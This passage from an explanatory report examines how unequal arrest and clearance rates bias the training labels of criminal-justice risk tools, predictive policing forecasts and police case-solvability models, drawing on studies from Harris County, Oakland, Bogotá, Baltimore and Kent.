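Comparing two people who commit a crime together avoids differences in city, victim and evidence. *The co-offender as counterfactual* (Lantz and Wenger, 2020) compares arrests within pairs of one Black and one White offender in NIBRS. Irby (2019), in *Researchers find black offenders more likely to be arrested than white offenders*, reports that the study used more than 400,000 partnerships from 2003 to 2012, and that the odds of arrest averaged 3.1% higher for the Black partner.

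That is a small difference in probability. If the White partner's chance of arrest is 50%, the Black partner's is 50.8%. *What If They Were White?* (Lantz, Wenger and Craig, 2021) found the effect particularly strong for assaults and homicides in which the victim was a White woman.

The design rules out differences between crimes as an explanation for the result, but not differences between the partners. One may have held the weapon, run faster, or been the only one the victim knew by name. NIBRS does not record who did what or anyone's criminal record. These differences would explain the result only if they usually made the Black partner easier or more urgent to arrest. The comparison cannot exclude that, so it does not establish Wenger's claim that every legal reason has been eliminated and only bias and discrimination remain.

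Criminal records seem to affect who is arrested. Stolzenberg and two co-authors (2020) found that Black suspects overall were not more likely to be arrested once prior records were accounted for. They warn that studies without this control may find a link between race and arrest that is not due to race. But Black suspects who had a record and a White victim were almost three times as likely to be arrested. People in a risk tool's training data generally have a record, so this group matters more for the tool than one would expect from its share of all offenders.

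The findings on co-offenders are compatible with lower arrest rates for Black offenders overall. Suppose that, in the invented figures for Memphis and Nashville, the arrest rate is 26% for Black offenders and 25% for White offenders in Memphis, and 51% and 50% in Nashville. The combined rates are then 34% for Black offenders and 44% for White offenders. Black offenders have the higher arrest rate in each city but the lower rate across the two, because a larger share of their crimes happens in Memphis, where arrest rates are lower.

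A comparison of partners also gives no information about crimes that police fail to solve. If police arrest neither partner, both get a 0 and the pair shows no difference, however little work the detectives did. The same limit applies to a study of 102,905 juvenile offenders in 17 states, described in Youth Today's *Is Race a Factor in Arrests?* (2003). Jeffrey Butts of the Urban Institute, a research organisation, said the study found no "gross discrimination at the point of arrest". Police could avoid such discrimination and still solve far fewer crimes in one neighbourhood than in another.

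### Why the victim's race seems not to matter in murder

Fogliato and colleagues found no clear effect of the victim's race on arrests for murder, but Campedelli found a gap in clearance even after matching similar cases. The National Academies' *Reducing Racial Inequality in Crime and Justice* (2023) also lists homicide clearance among the outcomes that show a clear racial hierarchy.

The studies probably disagree mainly because they include different murders. Fogliato and colleagues needed the offender's race, so they had to leave out killings where police had no idea who was responsible. Those are the hardest cases to solve, and the national studies count them. Leaving them out raises the overall rates considerably. The 2021 study's arrest rates for murder are 67% and 73%, while Campedelli's clearance rates from NIBRS are 52% for Black victims and 64% for others, even though his figures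 include exceptional clearances.

Leaving out cases in which the offender's race is unknown can completely hide a gap in arrest rates. Suppose that police make an arrest in 60 of 100 killings of White victims and 48 of 100 killings of Black victims. They know the killer's race in every solved case and, from witness descriptions, in 15 of the 40 unsolved cases with White victims and 12 of the 52 with Black victims. A study restricted to cases in which the killer's race is known would find an arrest rate of 80% for both groups (60 / 75 and 48 / 60) instead of the 12-point gap.

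The gap vanishes entirely here because police less often have a description in the unsolved killings of Black victims, as one would expect if witnesses to those killings were more afraid or detectives found fewer witnesses. Even if police had a description in 30% of the unsolved cases in both groups, the arrest rates would be 83% and 75%, and the gap would shrink from 12 points to about 8.

Excluding exceptional clearances works in the same direction. Police close a larger share of murders by White offenders this way, and White offenders kill most White murder victims, so the exclusion removes part of the clearance advantage for White victims. Murders are also rare compared with assaults, which makes a modest effect harder to detect.

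For assault and robbery, the restriction probably distorts the results less, since most victims see their attacker. It still removes some of the cases that police are least likely to solve, such as attacks from behind or by someone in a mask. If such cases are more common among Black victims, even the robbery gap measured in the 16 states is an underestimate.

Studies that group murders by victim can keep the cases with no known offender. The Bureau of Justice Statistics' *Homicide Victimization in the United States, 2023* (2025) does so with newer NIBRS data, breaking down homicides by type of clearance and by the victim's characteristics. It fills in missing details with estimates and weights some records more heavily to make up for police agencies that did not report. This helps with the gaps in coverage that limited the 2021 study, but unidentified killers still have no recorded race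 or arrest for these homicides and are missing from training data. "Methods for correcting the bias" explains why NIBRS cannot supply a ready-made correction for the missing labels.

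## Simulations of biased records in risk tools and crime forecasts

Arrest rates show how often police catch offenders, but not how much the missing arrests distort a risk score. Measuring this distortion would require a complete record of each person's offences, which does not exist. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* quotes Zanger-Tishler and colleagues' warning that estimating true offending directly is difficult and perhaps impossible. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judicial decisions, notes that field studies of risk tools rarely discuss distortions in their data.

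Researchers simulate the unrecorded crimes under stated assumptions, then compare a tool's output with all the crimes in the simulation. Whether the results apply to real tools depends on those assumptions.

### Unseen crimes in Harris County

Zilka and colleagues studied how differently risk tools score Black and White people who have committed the same crimes, rather than people with the same arrests. They took a random sample of 10,000 people from the Harris County court records for 1992 to 2012 and scored each person on the two Public Safety Assessment scales, OGRS and the Virginia Pretrial Risk Assessment Instrument (VPRAI). All four use age or criminal record or both, and none uses race. For example, the Public Safety Assessment scale for any new arrest gives two points to people aged 22 or younger, three for a pending charge and up to two for past violent convictions. It converts the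 total into a score from 1 to 6.

The first comparison was between Black and White people of the same sex and age band with similar numbers of arrests for each type of offence. The average gap in scores was small, between 0.5 and 2.8 points on a scale of 0 to 100.

They then used those arrests to estimate the total number of crimes. For drug offences and drink-driving, they took arrest rates from the National Survey on Drug Use and Health, in which people report their own behaviour. For theft, assault, robbery and sex offences, they used victims' answers to the NCVS. At an arrest rate of 10%, for example, 100 arrests imply about 1,000 offences, 900 of them missing from the records.

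They then distributed the missing offences by lottery among the members of the group. Everyone had some chance of receiving one, and people with more arrests for that type of offence had a higher chance. Finally, they matched Black and White people again, this time on all their crimes, recorded and simulated. This changed the pairs but not the scores, because courts calculate the scores from real records.

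Suppose that police make an arrest for 10% of drug offences by Black men over 30 and 4% of those by White men of the same age. *Differential Enforcement and the Progression of Disparities within the Criminal Justice System* (Zilka, Ashurst and colleagues, 2022) estimated this ratio of 2.5 for drug and drink-driving offences. At these rates, two arrests represent 20 offences by a Black man and 50 by a White man. Matching on arrests pairs these two men, whose scores will be similar. If we match on offences instead, the White man is paired with a Black man who has five arrests, which also represent 50 offences. The Black man's longer record gives him a higher score.

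| Scale | Black–White gap, matched on arrests | Black–White gap, matched on simulated crimes |
|---|---|---|
| Public Safety Assessment, any new arrest | 1.1 points | 7.1 points |
| Public Safety Assessment, new violent arrest | 0.9 points | 4.7 points |
| OGRS | 0.5 points | 4.5 points |
| VPRAI | 2.8 points | 10.7 points |

Black people had higher average scores in every comparison, and the gap grew from 0.5–2.8 points to roughly 4.5–11 points. These points are percentages of each scale's range, not probabilities of re-arrest. On the six-step scale for any new arrest, 7.1 points is about a third of a step.

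The four scales have fixed weights, so the study measures how unequal arrest rates distort the inputs to a score but does not test the labels developers used to choose those weights. Two people with the same number of past crimes may differ in how likely they are to commit another, so a gap between their scores does not prove either score wrong.

### Assumptions behind the gap

No data show what share of a group's crimes was committed by people who already have an arrest record. Zilka and colleagues assumed 100% for their main results, and also tried 80%, 50% and 30%, as well as estimates that varied by group and offence. In the example with 1,000 offences and 100 arrests, a share of 50% leaves 400 missing offences to distribute instead of 900. The estimated shares produced slightly smaller gaps. But for violence and property crime, the researchers based these estimates on the proportion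 of people with at least two arrests for the offence. This uses re-arrest as a proxy for reoffending, the practice they set out to examine.

No public data show how closely unrecorded crimes follow arrests within a group, so the researchers varied the lottery's weight on prior arrests from 1 to 10. They also changed the time window, the matching categories and the method of averaging arrest rates. The gap between Black and White people persisted in every test and depended more on the choice of scale than on these settings.

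The 2022 version of the work raised the weight on prior arrests to 100 and compared people with the same score. Zilka and colleagues estimated that Black people with low scores had committed fewer crimes than White people with low scores. Among people with high scores, which group had committed fewer crimes depended on the weight. The evidence of bias against Black defendants is therefore weaker for those with high scores, whom courts are most likely to detain.

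The arrest rates are national averages, which may not fit Harris County. To test the effect, the 2023 study multiplied the arrest rates for Black people by two, three and five. The gap on the scale for any new arrest rose from 7.1 points to 8.5, 11.1 and 14.2. Zilka and colleagues tested only increases, reasoning that a smaller disparity would not add to the harm. They therefore did not test the possibility that matters most for unequal clearance, that local police catch a smaller share of Black offenders than the national surveys suggest.

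### The role of drug and drink-driving arrests

The arrest rates in the simulation combine reporting, discovery and clearance, so the results do not show how much each contributes. Drug and drink-driving arrests seem to account for much of the gap. These offences are numerous, and Zilka and colleagues name them as a likely cause of the bias in the score for any new arrest. Matching on simulated crimes added 6.0 points to the gap in that score but only 3.8 to the gap in the violent-arrest score.

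Even the 3.8 points may not come from violent crime. The violent-arrest scale adds a point for any past conviction and another for any pending charge, so a drug case can raise it. The VPRAI, which had the largest gap, adds a point for a history of drug abuse, and the researchers inferred that history from drug convictions. None of their sensitivity tests removed drug and drink-driving offences, so we don't know how much of the gap would remain without them.

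A simulation limited to violence could give the opposite result. If police arrest a smaller share of Black robbers than of White robbers, as they did in the 16 states, Black robbers would average more robberies per arrest. Among Black and White people matched on the crimes they committed, the White people would then have longer robbery records and tend to score higher.

The Hispanic results are too weak to show whether arrests for drugs and drink-driving are enough to create a large gap. The gap between Hispanic and non-Hispanic White people was 0.3 to 1.2 points when the researchers matched on arrests and 0.2 to 0.9 when they matched on simulated crimes. The NCVS sample was too small to estimate Hispanic arrest rates, so the simulation used the White rates for everything except drugs and drink-driving. Hispanic men also had higher arrest rates than White men for those two offences, so one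 might expect a large gap here too if those arrests were enough to create one. But the results changed considerably with the settings, and the main settings gave the smallest gaps. Hispanic ethnicity in the court database was also inferred from surnames.

### Drug crime in Oakland

Forecasts of where crime will happen depend less on clearance than on which crimes victims report and officers discover. In *To predict and serve?* (2016), Kristian Lum and William Isaac examined police discovery of drug crime in Oakland, California.

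One study combined a national drug-use survey with a synthetic population, an artificial list of residents that matches a city's census profile, to estimate the number of drug users in each grid square. Estimated drug use was spread fairly evenly across the city, but drug arrests were about 200 times as common in two largely non-White, low-income areas as elsewhere.

Lum and Isaac then gave the police records to the published algorithm of PredPol, a commercial forecasting program. In this algorithm, as in earthquake models, each recorded event temporarily raises the expected rate nearby. For each day of 2011, the algorithm marked the squares with the highest predicted crime as hot spots. Black residents would have experienced targeted policing at about twice the rate of White residents, although the two groups used drugs at similar rates.

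In a second test, the researchers added 20% to the recorded crime in each hot spot, to represent what extra patrols might find, and fed the new records back into the algorithm. The predicted gap between hot spots and other areas widened over the year. This result rests on the assumption that patrols find more crime, which is reasonable for drug possession but less so for burglary, where police usually depend on the victim's call.

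PredPol objected that it does not forecast drug crime or train on arrests. In *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, published by the human rights research group HRDAG, Lum and Isaac replied that their data were crime reports, including some that had not led to an arrest. They chose drugs because health surveys provide an independent measure of drug use. They also defended their assumption that people use drugs near home, noting that about 65% of the incidents involved possession. The reply supports the claim that biased records produce biased forecasts, but it does not show that PredPol's forecasts of burglary or car theft had the same bias.

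PredPol's founders later ran their own study in Los Angeles and, according to The Markup (2021), reported that people of colour were arrested at about the same rate whether the software or human analysts chose the hot spots. This suggests the software was no worse than the analysts, but it cannot show whether either was accurate, because both may have relied on the same biased records.

### Feedback from patrols

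*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) explains mathematically why such loops form. The model has one officer and two areas, one represented by red balls in an urn and the other by black balls. Each morning a ball drawn at random determines which area the officer visits, and the officer learns nothing about the other area that day. If the officer finds a crime, another ball of the same colour goes into the urn, which makes a return visit more likely.

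If both areas have the same crime rate, the long-run split of patrols is random and depends on the balls in the urn at the start. If an officer has a 10% chance of finding a crime in one area and an 11% chance in the other, the second area eventually gets all the patrols, although a split proportional to crime would give it only 52%.

Crimes that residents report reduce the problem because they enter the records no matter where the officer goes. The next table applies the paper's formula to the same two areas.

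| Weight of residents' reports in the data | Long-run share of patrols sent to the 11% area |
|---|---|
| 0% | 100% |
| 10% | 62% |
| 50% | 54% |
| 100% | 52% |

The runaway result therefore applies mainly to offences that police discover themselves. When Ensign and colleagues ran the model with Oakland's drug data and no reports, every patrol eventually went to the busier of two areas, which should have received 56.7% of patrols. When reports and discoveries have equal weight, the formula gives that area about 60%.

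"Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing" proposes removing some of the crimes that officers discover from the training data, in proportion to how heavily each area is patrolled. If an area gets 90% of the patrols, 90% of the crimes discovered there are dropped, compared with 10% in an area that gets 10% of the patrols. In simulations with PredPol's algorithm, the forecasts then fluctuated around the correct split between areas. Reported crimes don't need this correction because they don't depend on where officers were sent.

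The correction assumes that reports and discoveries both track true crime, and Ensign and colleagues acknowledge that it may fail otherwise. Suppose two areas have equal crime and officers find it equally easily in both, but residents of one report it twice as often. By the same formula, that area will get two-thirds of the patrols. Sending officers to both areas does not correct the gap in reporting.

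### Unequal reporting in Bogotá

Akpinar, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova (2021), in *The effect of differential victim crime reporting on predictive policing systems*, tested the defence that forecasts are sound if they use only victims' reports. They chose Bogotá because its chamber of commerce had surveyed about 10,000 residents and published results by district. Depending on the district, 5% to 18% of residents had been victims of crime in the first half of 2014, and 13% to 33% of victims had told the police.

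The researchers generated six years of artificial crimes with a model similar to PredPol's and adjusted the number in each district to match the survey. They then deleted crimes at random until the share left in each district matched its reporting rate in the survey. They trained one forecasting model on all the crimes and another on only the reported ones. Each day, each model picked the 50 one-kilometre squares with the highest predicted crime.

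The model trained on all crimes predicted about the right number of hot spots in each district. The model trained on reported crimes predicted only 20.4% of the correct number in Usaquén, where victims reported 13% of crimes, and 126.1% in Kennedy, where they reported 28%. A square in a low-reporting district also needed more crime to become a hot spot.

| District | Victims who report | True crime needed for a hot spot, relative to the city average |
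|---|---|---|
| Usaquén | 13% | 138% |
| Rafael Uribe Uribe | 15% | 162% |
| Kennedy | 28% | 60% |
| Puente Aranda | 32% | 71% |

The bias did not consistently favour rich or poor districts. Usaquén is among the city's wealthiest districts, but Ciudad Bolívar, which has large slums, also had a low reporting rate of 17%. The pattern could be different in the United States. Akpinar and colleagues cite a study in which victims reported 44% of assaults where the victim and offender were both Black, compared with 25% to 33% for other racial pairings. If that pattern held within a city, forecasts based on reports could overstate violence in Black neighbourhoods relative to others.

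Dividing each forecast by the district's reporting rate brought the number of hot spots closer to the true number, but often did not identify the right squares. Suppose two squares in a district with a 20% reporting rate each have ten crimes, and by chance victims report three in one square and one in the other. Dividing by 20% gives estimates of 15 and five, so the first square still appears to have three times as much crime as the second. A simpler model that averaged past crime counts had the same problems, which suggests that they come more from the data than from the choice of algorithm.

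The simulation favored the forecasting model because it generated artificial crimes with nearly the same equations that the model used to predict them. Real forecasts would also have other errors. The survey recorded where victims lived rather than where the crimes took place, so a police force could not safely use such rates to correct its own forecasts. *Urban Representation Learning for Identifying Potential Disparities in Crime Reporting* (2026) instead compares each area's crime records with those of similar areas. This method can identify unusual reporting patterns but does not estimate how many crimes are missing.

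Akpinar and colleagues also kept reporting rates fixed, whereas real victims may change their behaviour in response to the police. *A Path-Dependent Agent-Based Microsimulation of Crime and Violence Reduction Policy Portfolios* (2026), which simulates policies in Bolivia, makes reporting depend partly on trust in institutions. In that model, a reform that improves trust can increase recorded crime even if actual crime stays the same. A forecasting system trained on those records could treat the increase in reporting as an increase in crime.

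### A newer test in Baltimore

In *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing*, Semsar, Waters and colleagues (2026) extended the earlier work by comparing PredPol's algorithm with hot-spot mapping, an older method that calculates where recent crimes are densest. They used real crime records from Baltimore to simulate 300 days of patrols from January 2019. Each officer in a neighbourhood had a 50% chance of detecting a crime there, so two officers had a 75% chance between them. The next day's forecast used the crimes that patrols detected and, in some runs, those that residents reported.

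The researchers tried eight settings, which varied the number of officers, the types of crime and whether residents reported any crimes. PredPol's algorithm detected the most crime in seven of the eight. In six, it also had the smallest racial gap in police presence relative to crime. But its distribution of officers across neighbourhoods became more unequal over time in all eight settings, while the distribution under hot-spot mapping based on a year or more of data did so in three. A longer simulation might therefore reverse the ranking.

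The direction of the bias depended on the crimes in the training data. Patrols shifted towards Black neighbourhoods when Semsar and colleagues trained PredPol's algorithm on aggravated assaults, but towards White neighbourhoods in most settings when they trained it on all crimes. The Oakland result is therefore not a general rule about which neighbourhoods police will over-police when they follow a forecast.

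The Baltimore study treats recorded crime as all the crime that happened and measures bias only relative to that record. Where it includes reporting, it gives every crime a 40% chance of being reported, regardless of neighbourhood. If residents of some neighbourhoods rarely call the police, the simulation underestimates crime there. The study tests how patrols and forecasts reinforce each other, but not the unequal reporting that mattered in Bogotá.

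### Applying the forecasts to unequal clearance

None of the simulated forecasts varies the clearance rate, but the Bogotá method could be adapted to vary it by deleting unsolved crimes as well as unreported ones. Suppose two districts each have 1,000 burglaries, and victims report half of them. Police make an arrest in 20% of the reported cases in one district and 10% in the other. A forecast based on reported incidents would use 500 burglaries from each district and treat the districts alike. A forecast based on cases with an arrest would use 100 from the first and 50 from the second, so the second district would appear to have half the burglary risk and would get fewer patrols.

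Low clearance does not start the feedback loop that Ensign and colleagues describe as long as developers use incidents. A closer parallel occurs when a model determines which cases detectives investigate, as "Police tools that predict whether a case will be solved" explains.

Forecasts can still affect individuals' risk scores. If a forecast sends more patrols to a neighbourhood, officers may make more drug arrests there, and residents will have longer records when a court assesses their risk. Zilka and colleagues warn that predictive policing could make risk tools less reliable in this way. The extra patrols would do little to identify an unknown robber, so the neighbourhood's records could contain too many drug arrests and too few arrests for violence.

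## Police tools that predict whether a case will be solved

Some police forces use a model to score new cases by how likely officers are to solve them, then close many of those with low scores. Because the model is trained to predict clearance, past neglect of a group's cases directly lowers the scores of that group's new cases. This harms victims whose cases are closed instead of investigated.

### Kent's Evidence-Based Investigative Tool

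Kent Police in England introduced the Evidence-Based Investigative Tool (EBIT) across the force in January 2018. *The Evidence-Based Investigative Tool (EBIT)* (McFadzien, Pughsley and colleagues, 2020) describes the version for minor assaults and public order offences, which excludes domestic abuse and hate crime.

After a preliminary investigation, control-room staff answer eight yes-or-no questions about the evidence. The software combines the answers into a score:

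z = −6.758 + 3.464 (named suspect) + 2.387 (victim supports prosecution) + 1.904 (forensic evidence) + 1.606 (reported within 28 days) + 1.413 (police evidence) + 0.676 (CCTV) + 0.629 (linked to other cases) + 0.380 (cooperative witness)

score = 1 / (1 + e^−z)

Each item in brackets counts as 1 for yes and 0 for no. The table applies the formula to cases reported within 28 days.

| Other evidence | Score |
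|---|---|
| None | 1% |
| Victim supports prosecution | 6% |
| Named suspect | 16% |
| Victim's support, witness, CCTV and linked cases, but no named suspect | 25% |
| Named suspect, witness, CCTV and linked cases, but no support from the victim | 49.9% |
| Named suspect and victim's support | 67% |

Cases that score above 50% go on to further investigation, though staff never see the score. For the rest, the software asks about the public interest, for example whether the victim has suffered repeated crimes or the suspect is on bail. Depending on the answers, it either refers the case to a supervisor or advises closing it unless new evidence appears.

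The developers fitted the formula to 1,004 cases from 2016, of which police had solved 482. A case counted as solved if the offender received a charge, a caution or a lesser sanction such as a penalty notice. Detectives read the files and left out anything learned after the preliminary investigation, so the inputs match what staff would know when they use the tool.

The scores overstate the chance that a case will be solved, because nearly half of the training cases were solved, compared with about 12% of all eligible cases that year. Adjusting the formula for this difference lowers a score of 67% to about 22%, and the 50% cut-off to about 13%.

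### How accurate the Kent tool is

In a test on 931 other cases from 2016, the tool recommended 289 for investigation, including 113 of the 139 that police had solved. It would have closed the other 26 solved cases. McFadzien and colleagues report a false negative rate of about 3%, but they divide the 26 by all 931 cases. The tool missed 19% of the solved cases.

The test also counts 616 unsolved cases as correct predictions. Some of them may have gone unsolved only because nobody worked on them, and the records can't show which.

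The tool performed worse in daily use than in the test. Staff applied it to 7,947 cases in the first half of 2018, and it selected 3,427 for investigation. Police solved 175 of those, or 5%, compared with 39% of the recommended cases in the test. The scores still helped to rank cases, since police solved more than 10% of those scoring above 90%. Few of the closed cases were solved, but this doesn't show that closing them was correct, because police seldom solve a case they have stopped investigating.

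### Checks for unequal effects in Kent

The developers left out whether the victim had been drinking, although drinking was associated with lower clearance, because they thought it unacceptable to treat drunk victims differently. They dropped the victim's age and sex after testing both and finding no significant effect. Ethnicity is not among the variables they list, and the evaluation does not compare scores, closures or missed cases between groups of victims.

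Such a comparison matters because some inputs may differ between groups even when the crimes are alike. The victim's support for a prosecution is the second most heavily weighted input. Rizzotti found that Black victims of non-fatal violence in Chicago refused to cooperate most often. If a similar difference existed in Kent, victims who distrust the police would have their cases investigated less often, which could give them more reason for distrust.

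Evidence also varies by place. In a 2012 thesis on burglary in the Thames Valley, Paine found that solvability factors were unevenly spread across the police area. Police using a tool based on these factors would investigate a larger share of burglaries in some districts than in others. Whether that disadvantages an ethnic group depends on who lives in each district.

### Norfolk's burglary model

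Much less is public about the model that Norfolk Constabulary used for burglaries. *Norfolk Constabulary (Police and criminal justice)* (2019) is a ruling by the Information Commissioner's Office on a request for information about the model. The force disclosed how many cases the algorithm had analysed but withheld everything else, on the grounds that answering would cost too much. The regulator accepted this but criticised the force for not helping the requester narrow the request. The ruling gives no inputs, accuracy figures or results by victim group.

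A published model from an unnamed UK force gives some idea of how such a tool works, though the model may not be Norfolk's. Olphin, Bandyopadhyay and Banerjee (2019) used 9,655 burglaries recorded between 2012 and 2015 in *Solving burglary offences*. They examined 253 variables, including 68 hand-coded from officers' notes, and found 40 associated with clearance. They built the model on half the cases and tested it on the other half, at two possible cut-offs.

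| | Cautious cut-off | Stricter cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| Solved cases the model would have closed | 41 of 577 (7%) | 75 of 577 (13%) |
| Unsolved cases the model would have closed | 1,521 of 3,950 (39%) | 2,041 of 3,950 (52%) |

Information about a suspect had the strongest association with clearance, apart from an arrest, which would automatically trigger an investigation. Burglaries of unemployed victims were slightly more likely to be solved. Cases in which officers had not made house-to-house enquiries were less likely to be solved. A model that includes this last factor penalises victims for an officer's omission, because the missing enquiries lower the case's score and give the force a reason not to investigate further.

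The police inspectorate HMICFRS found in *The police response to burglary, robbery and other acquisitive crime* that forces too often missed opportunities when victims first reported a crime. It also warned that screening can overlook the harm these crimes cause.

### Where forces use these tools now

The developers have built versions of EBIT for four forces: Kent, Dyfed-Powys, West Yorkshire, and Avon and Somerset. The Cambridge Centre for Evidence-Based Policing's *Research and Consultancy* lists these versions but not which are still in use. EBIT is not on Avon and Somerset Police's 2026 list of AI tools, but the force counted only standalone AI products, which could exclude a formula built into its case software.

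It is also unclear whether Norfolk still uses its model. The College of Policing (2023), the professional body for police in England and Wales, now tells forces to send every residential burglary for further investigation. A force that follows this guidance could use a score to prioritize these burglaries, but not to close them at the start.

Newer police AI mostly handles calls and evidence. The UK government's *Police use of artificial intelligence (AI) factsheet* describes systems that help sort non-emergency calls, and Sims (2026) reports that PoliceAI, a new national programme, will run trials in up to ten forces to help officers sort and summarise digital evidence. These systems could affect clearance by changing which evidence officers see, although they do not predict it.

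Northumbria University's *AI in policing* (2026) counted 70 AI tools in the criminal justice system of England and Wales, 27 of them in live use. The researchers recommend mandatory public registers, which could show which forces still score cases for solvability.

### A model that uses the victim's race

*Explainable Machine Learning for Predicting Homicide Clearance in the United States* (Campedelli, 2022) shows what an algorithm learns when developers include victims' characteristics, though no police force is known to have used its model. Campedelli compared nine algorithms using Murder Accountability Project records of 792,439 victims killed between 1976 and 2019, training each algorithm on 70% of the cases and testing it on the rest.

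The best model was XGBoost, which combines many small decision trees. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its success rates on solved and unsolved cases, was 76.7%, compared with about 75% for simple regression models and 50% for guessing. When XGBoost predicted that a case was solved, it was right 86% of the time, compared with about 71% for a model that called every case solved. Separate models for each state ranged from 49% balanced accuracy in North Dakota, no better than guessing, to 85% in Nebraska.

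Campedelli then used SHAP, a method that divides each prediction among the inputs according to how much each one raised or lowered it. Undetermined circumstances had the largest average effect, followed by the number of offenders, whether the killing arose from an argument, and whether the victim was female. Three other facts about victims were in the top 20: whether the victim was under six years old, whether the victim was Black, and how many people were killed.

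The predicted chance of clearance was higher for female victims and young children. It was generally lower for Black victims, though the national pattern was mixed and the gap was clearer in some states, including Michigan, Massachusetts and Missouri. A police force that used these scores to allocate detectives would give Black victims less attention, whether their lower scores reflect less police effort or harder cases.

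The accuracy figures also overstate how useful the model would be at the start of an investigation, because some of its inputs can depend on whether police solved the case. Campedelli's later study has the same problem. He left out the victim's relationship to the offender, which was unknown in 92.6% of unsolved cases, but kept the circumstances of the crime. The Kent developers avoided this problem by excluding information from later in the investigation.

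### How a tool can widen a clearance gap

Suppose police have a 50% chance of solving any case with full effort and a 20% chance with minimal effort, whoever the victim is. In the past, they made a full effort in 80% of cases with victims from group A and 40% of cases with victims from group B. A model trained on the results can identify the victim's group from its inputs. The force then decides to make a full effort only in cases that score above 40% and a minimal effort in the rest.

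| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of clearance with full effort | 50% | 50% |
| Cases given full effort in the past | 80% | 40% |
| Past clearance rate, used as the score | 44% | 32% |
| Cases given full effort under the rule | 100% | 0% |
| Clearance rate the next year | 50% | 20% |

The gap in clearance rates grows from 12 points to 30, although the cases are equally solvable. If the developers retrain the model on the new year's records, it will score A's cases at 50% and B's at 20%. The force will then make the same decisions again, and the scores will match the outcomes exactly. As with patrol forecasts, the tool's predictions influence police decisions, which shape the data that later seem to confirm those predictions.

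A cut-off of 30% would instead have closed the gap, because the force would have fully investigated both groups' cases. But it would then have had to investigate every case, which the tool was meant to avoid.

The 40% rule does not make better use of detectives either. If the groups are the same size, the force gives full effort to half of its cases and solves 35% overall. Choosing half by lottery would also solve 35%, with no gap between the groups, because full effort adds 30 points to the chance of solving any case. The model predicts which cases police will solve, but to be efficient, a force needs to know where extra work would make the most difference. A case that needs very little work to solve can have a high score and gain little from a detective.

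Such a tool would also change the labels used to train a court's risk tool. Suppose every cleared case ends in an arrest and, as in the invented city, 80% of each group's offences are against its own members. Under the rule, B's victims get fewer investigations, and the labelling probability for offenders from B falls from 34.4% to 26%, which lowers their risk scores. For offenders from A, the probability rises from 41.6% to 44%. If the groups reoffend equally, A's average risk score goes from 21% higher than B's to 69% higher.

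Effects in practice would probably be smaller, because evidence differs between cases, few inputs indicate a victim's group so clearly, and supervisors can override the software.

### Scarce detectives and consistent decisions

Police cannot investigate everything fully. Recorded violence and public order offences in England and Wales doubled in five years, mainly because recording rules changed, while the number of charges and cautions stayed almost the same. McFadzien and colleagues argue that working on minor cases that have no real chance of being solved takes time away from investigating serious violence. Boston's experience suggests that extra effort can raise clearance, so moving detectives to cases where they can make a difference could help victims.

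Police forces without a tool still have to choose which cases to investigate, and an officer's private judgement may be more biased than a formula and harder to inspect. A tool could also help neglected victims by identifying well-evidenced cases that detectives would have ignored. Olphin and colleagues suggest that some of the 2,429 unsolved burglaries selected by their cautious cut-off were missed opportunities.

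In Kent, the same eight answers produce the same score in every district. This removes differences in how officers allocate cases, but not in how officers gather the evidence. Suppose a witness exists in 60% of cases in each of two districts, and officers look for one in 80% of cases in the first district and 40% in the second, regardless of whether one exists. If they find every witness who exists in the cases where they look, they will record one in 48% of cases in the first district and 24% in the second. If both districts then investigate only cases with a recorded witness, the first will investigate twice the share of its cases that the second does.

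Human review offers limited protection against this. Kent's public interest questions cover vulnerability and repeat victimisation, but not whether officers did the preliminary work properly. Northumbria University found that human oversight of the AI tools it mapped often existed in name only.

### Random checks of low-scored cases

The best safeguard is to investigate a random sample of low-scored cases anyway. McFadzien and Sherman (2021), in *Hold them or fold them*, did this with 788 of Kent's minor violence cases, all of which were fully investigated.

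| Tool's recommendation | Cases | Solved |
|---|---|---|
| Investigate | 360 | 19 (5.3%) |
| Close | 428 | 3 (0.7%) |

This is much better evidence than the clearance rate of cases the force had already closed. It suggests that Kent lost few clearances by following the tool, although the three that the tool would have missed were 14% of all those solved. The 0.7% has a margin of error of about 0.1% to 2%.

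Three solved cases are far too few to compare groups of victims. If the true solve rates among low-scored cases were 1% for one group and 0.5% for another, a force would need about 4,700 randomly chosen cases from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. It would also have to record the victims' ethnicity.

Even a large check can miss the bias if detectives work on the selected cases as they always have. In the invented force, the result for B's low-scored cases depends on how much effort detectives put into them.

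| Effort on the randomly chosen cases | Cases solved | Apparent result |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal in every case | 20% | The original score of 32% was too high |
| Full in 40% of cases, as in the past | 32% | The original score was accurate |
| Full in every case | 50% | The original score was too low |

The check can show that B's cases were as solvable as A's only if detectives investigate them fully, so a force would need to log the work done on each selected case and compare it between groups. Some evidence may also be gone by the time the check begins. If officers failed to collect CCTV footage in the first days and the owner's system has since erased it, a detective who works hard on the case may still fail to solve it, and the tool's low score will count as correct.

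## Methods for detecting the bias

A police force can test a solvability score by fully investigating a random sample of cases, but a court cannot test a risk score this way because nobody can find out every crime a released defendant committed. Auditors rely on recorded outcomes instead, and *Man and machine* notes that biased data can distort a model's evaluation as well as its training. To detect label bias, an auditor needs outside evidence about the labels or explicit assumptions about how wrong they are.

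### Why a calibration audit fails

Auditors usually take people with similar scores and check whether police re-arrested the same share of each racial group. They often do this by fitting a logistic regression that predicts re-arrest from the score, then adding race as a predictor. If race makes no statistically significant difference, they conclude that the tool is calibrated for each group.

In the invented city, a model that used only group membership would give A's members a score of about 17% and B's members about 13%.

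| Per 1,000 people released | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Score | 17% | 13% |
| Re-arrested | 170 | 130 |
| Reoffended | 300 | 300 |

The scores match the re-arrests exactly, so the tool passes, although the two groups reoffend equally.

The model could also pass the audit if it used more inputs and people from both groups received the same score. Suppose that police re-arrest 17% of the people who score 17%, whichever group they belong to. The auditor would see the same re-arrest rate in both groups, even though about 30% of A's members at that score reoffended, given a labelling probability of 56% (17 / 0.56), compared with about 39% of B's, given a labelling probability of 44% (17 / 0.44).

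Forcing a model to satisfy calibration or other common fairness criteria does not correct the error caused by label bias and can worsen predictions for most groups, according to a 2019 result by Blum and Stangl cited in *Detecting labeling bias using influence functions* (2026).

### Comparing arrests with surveys

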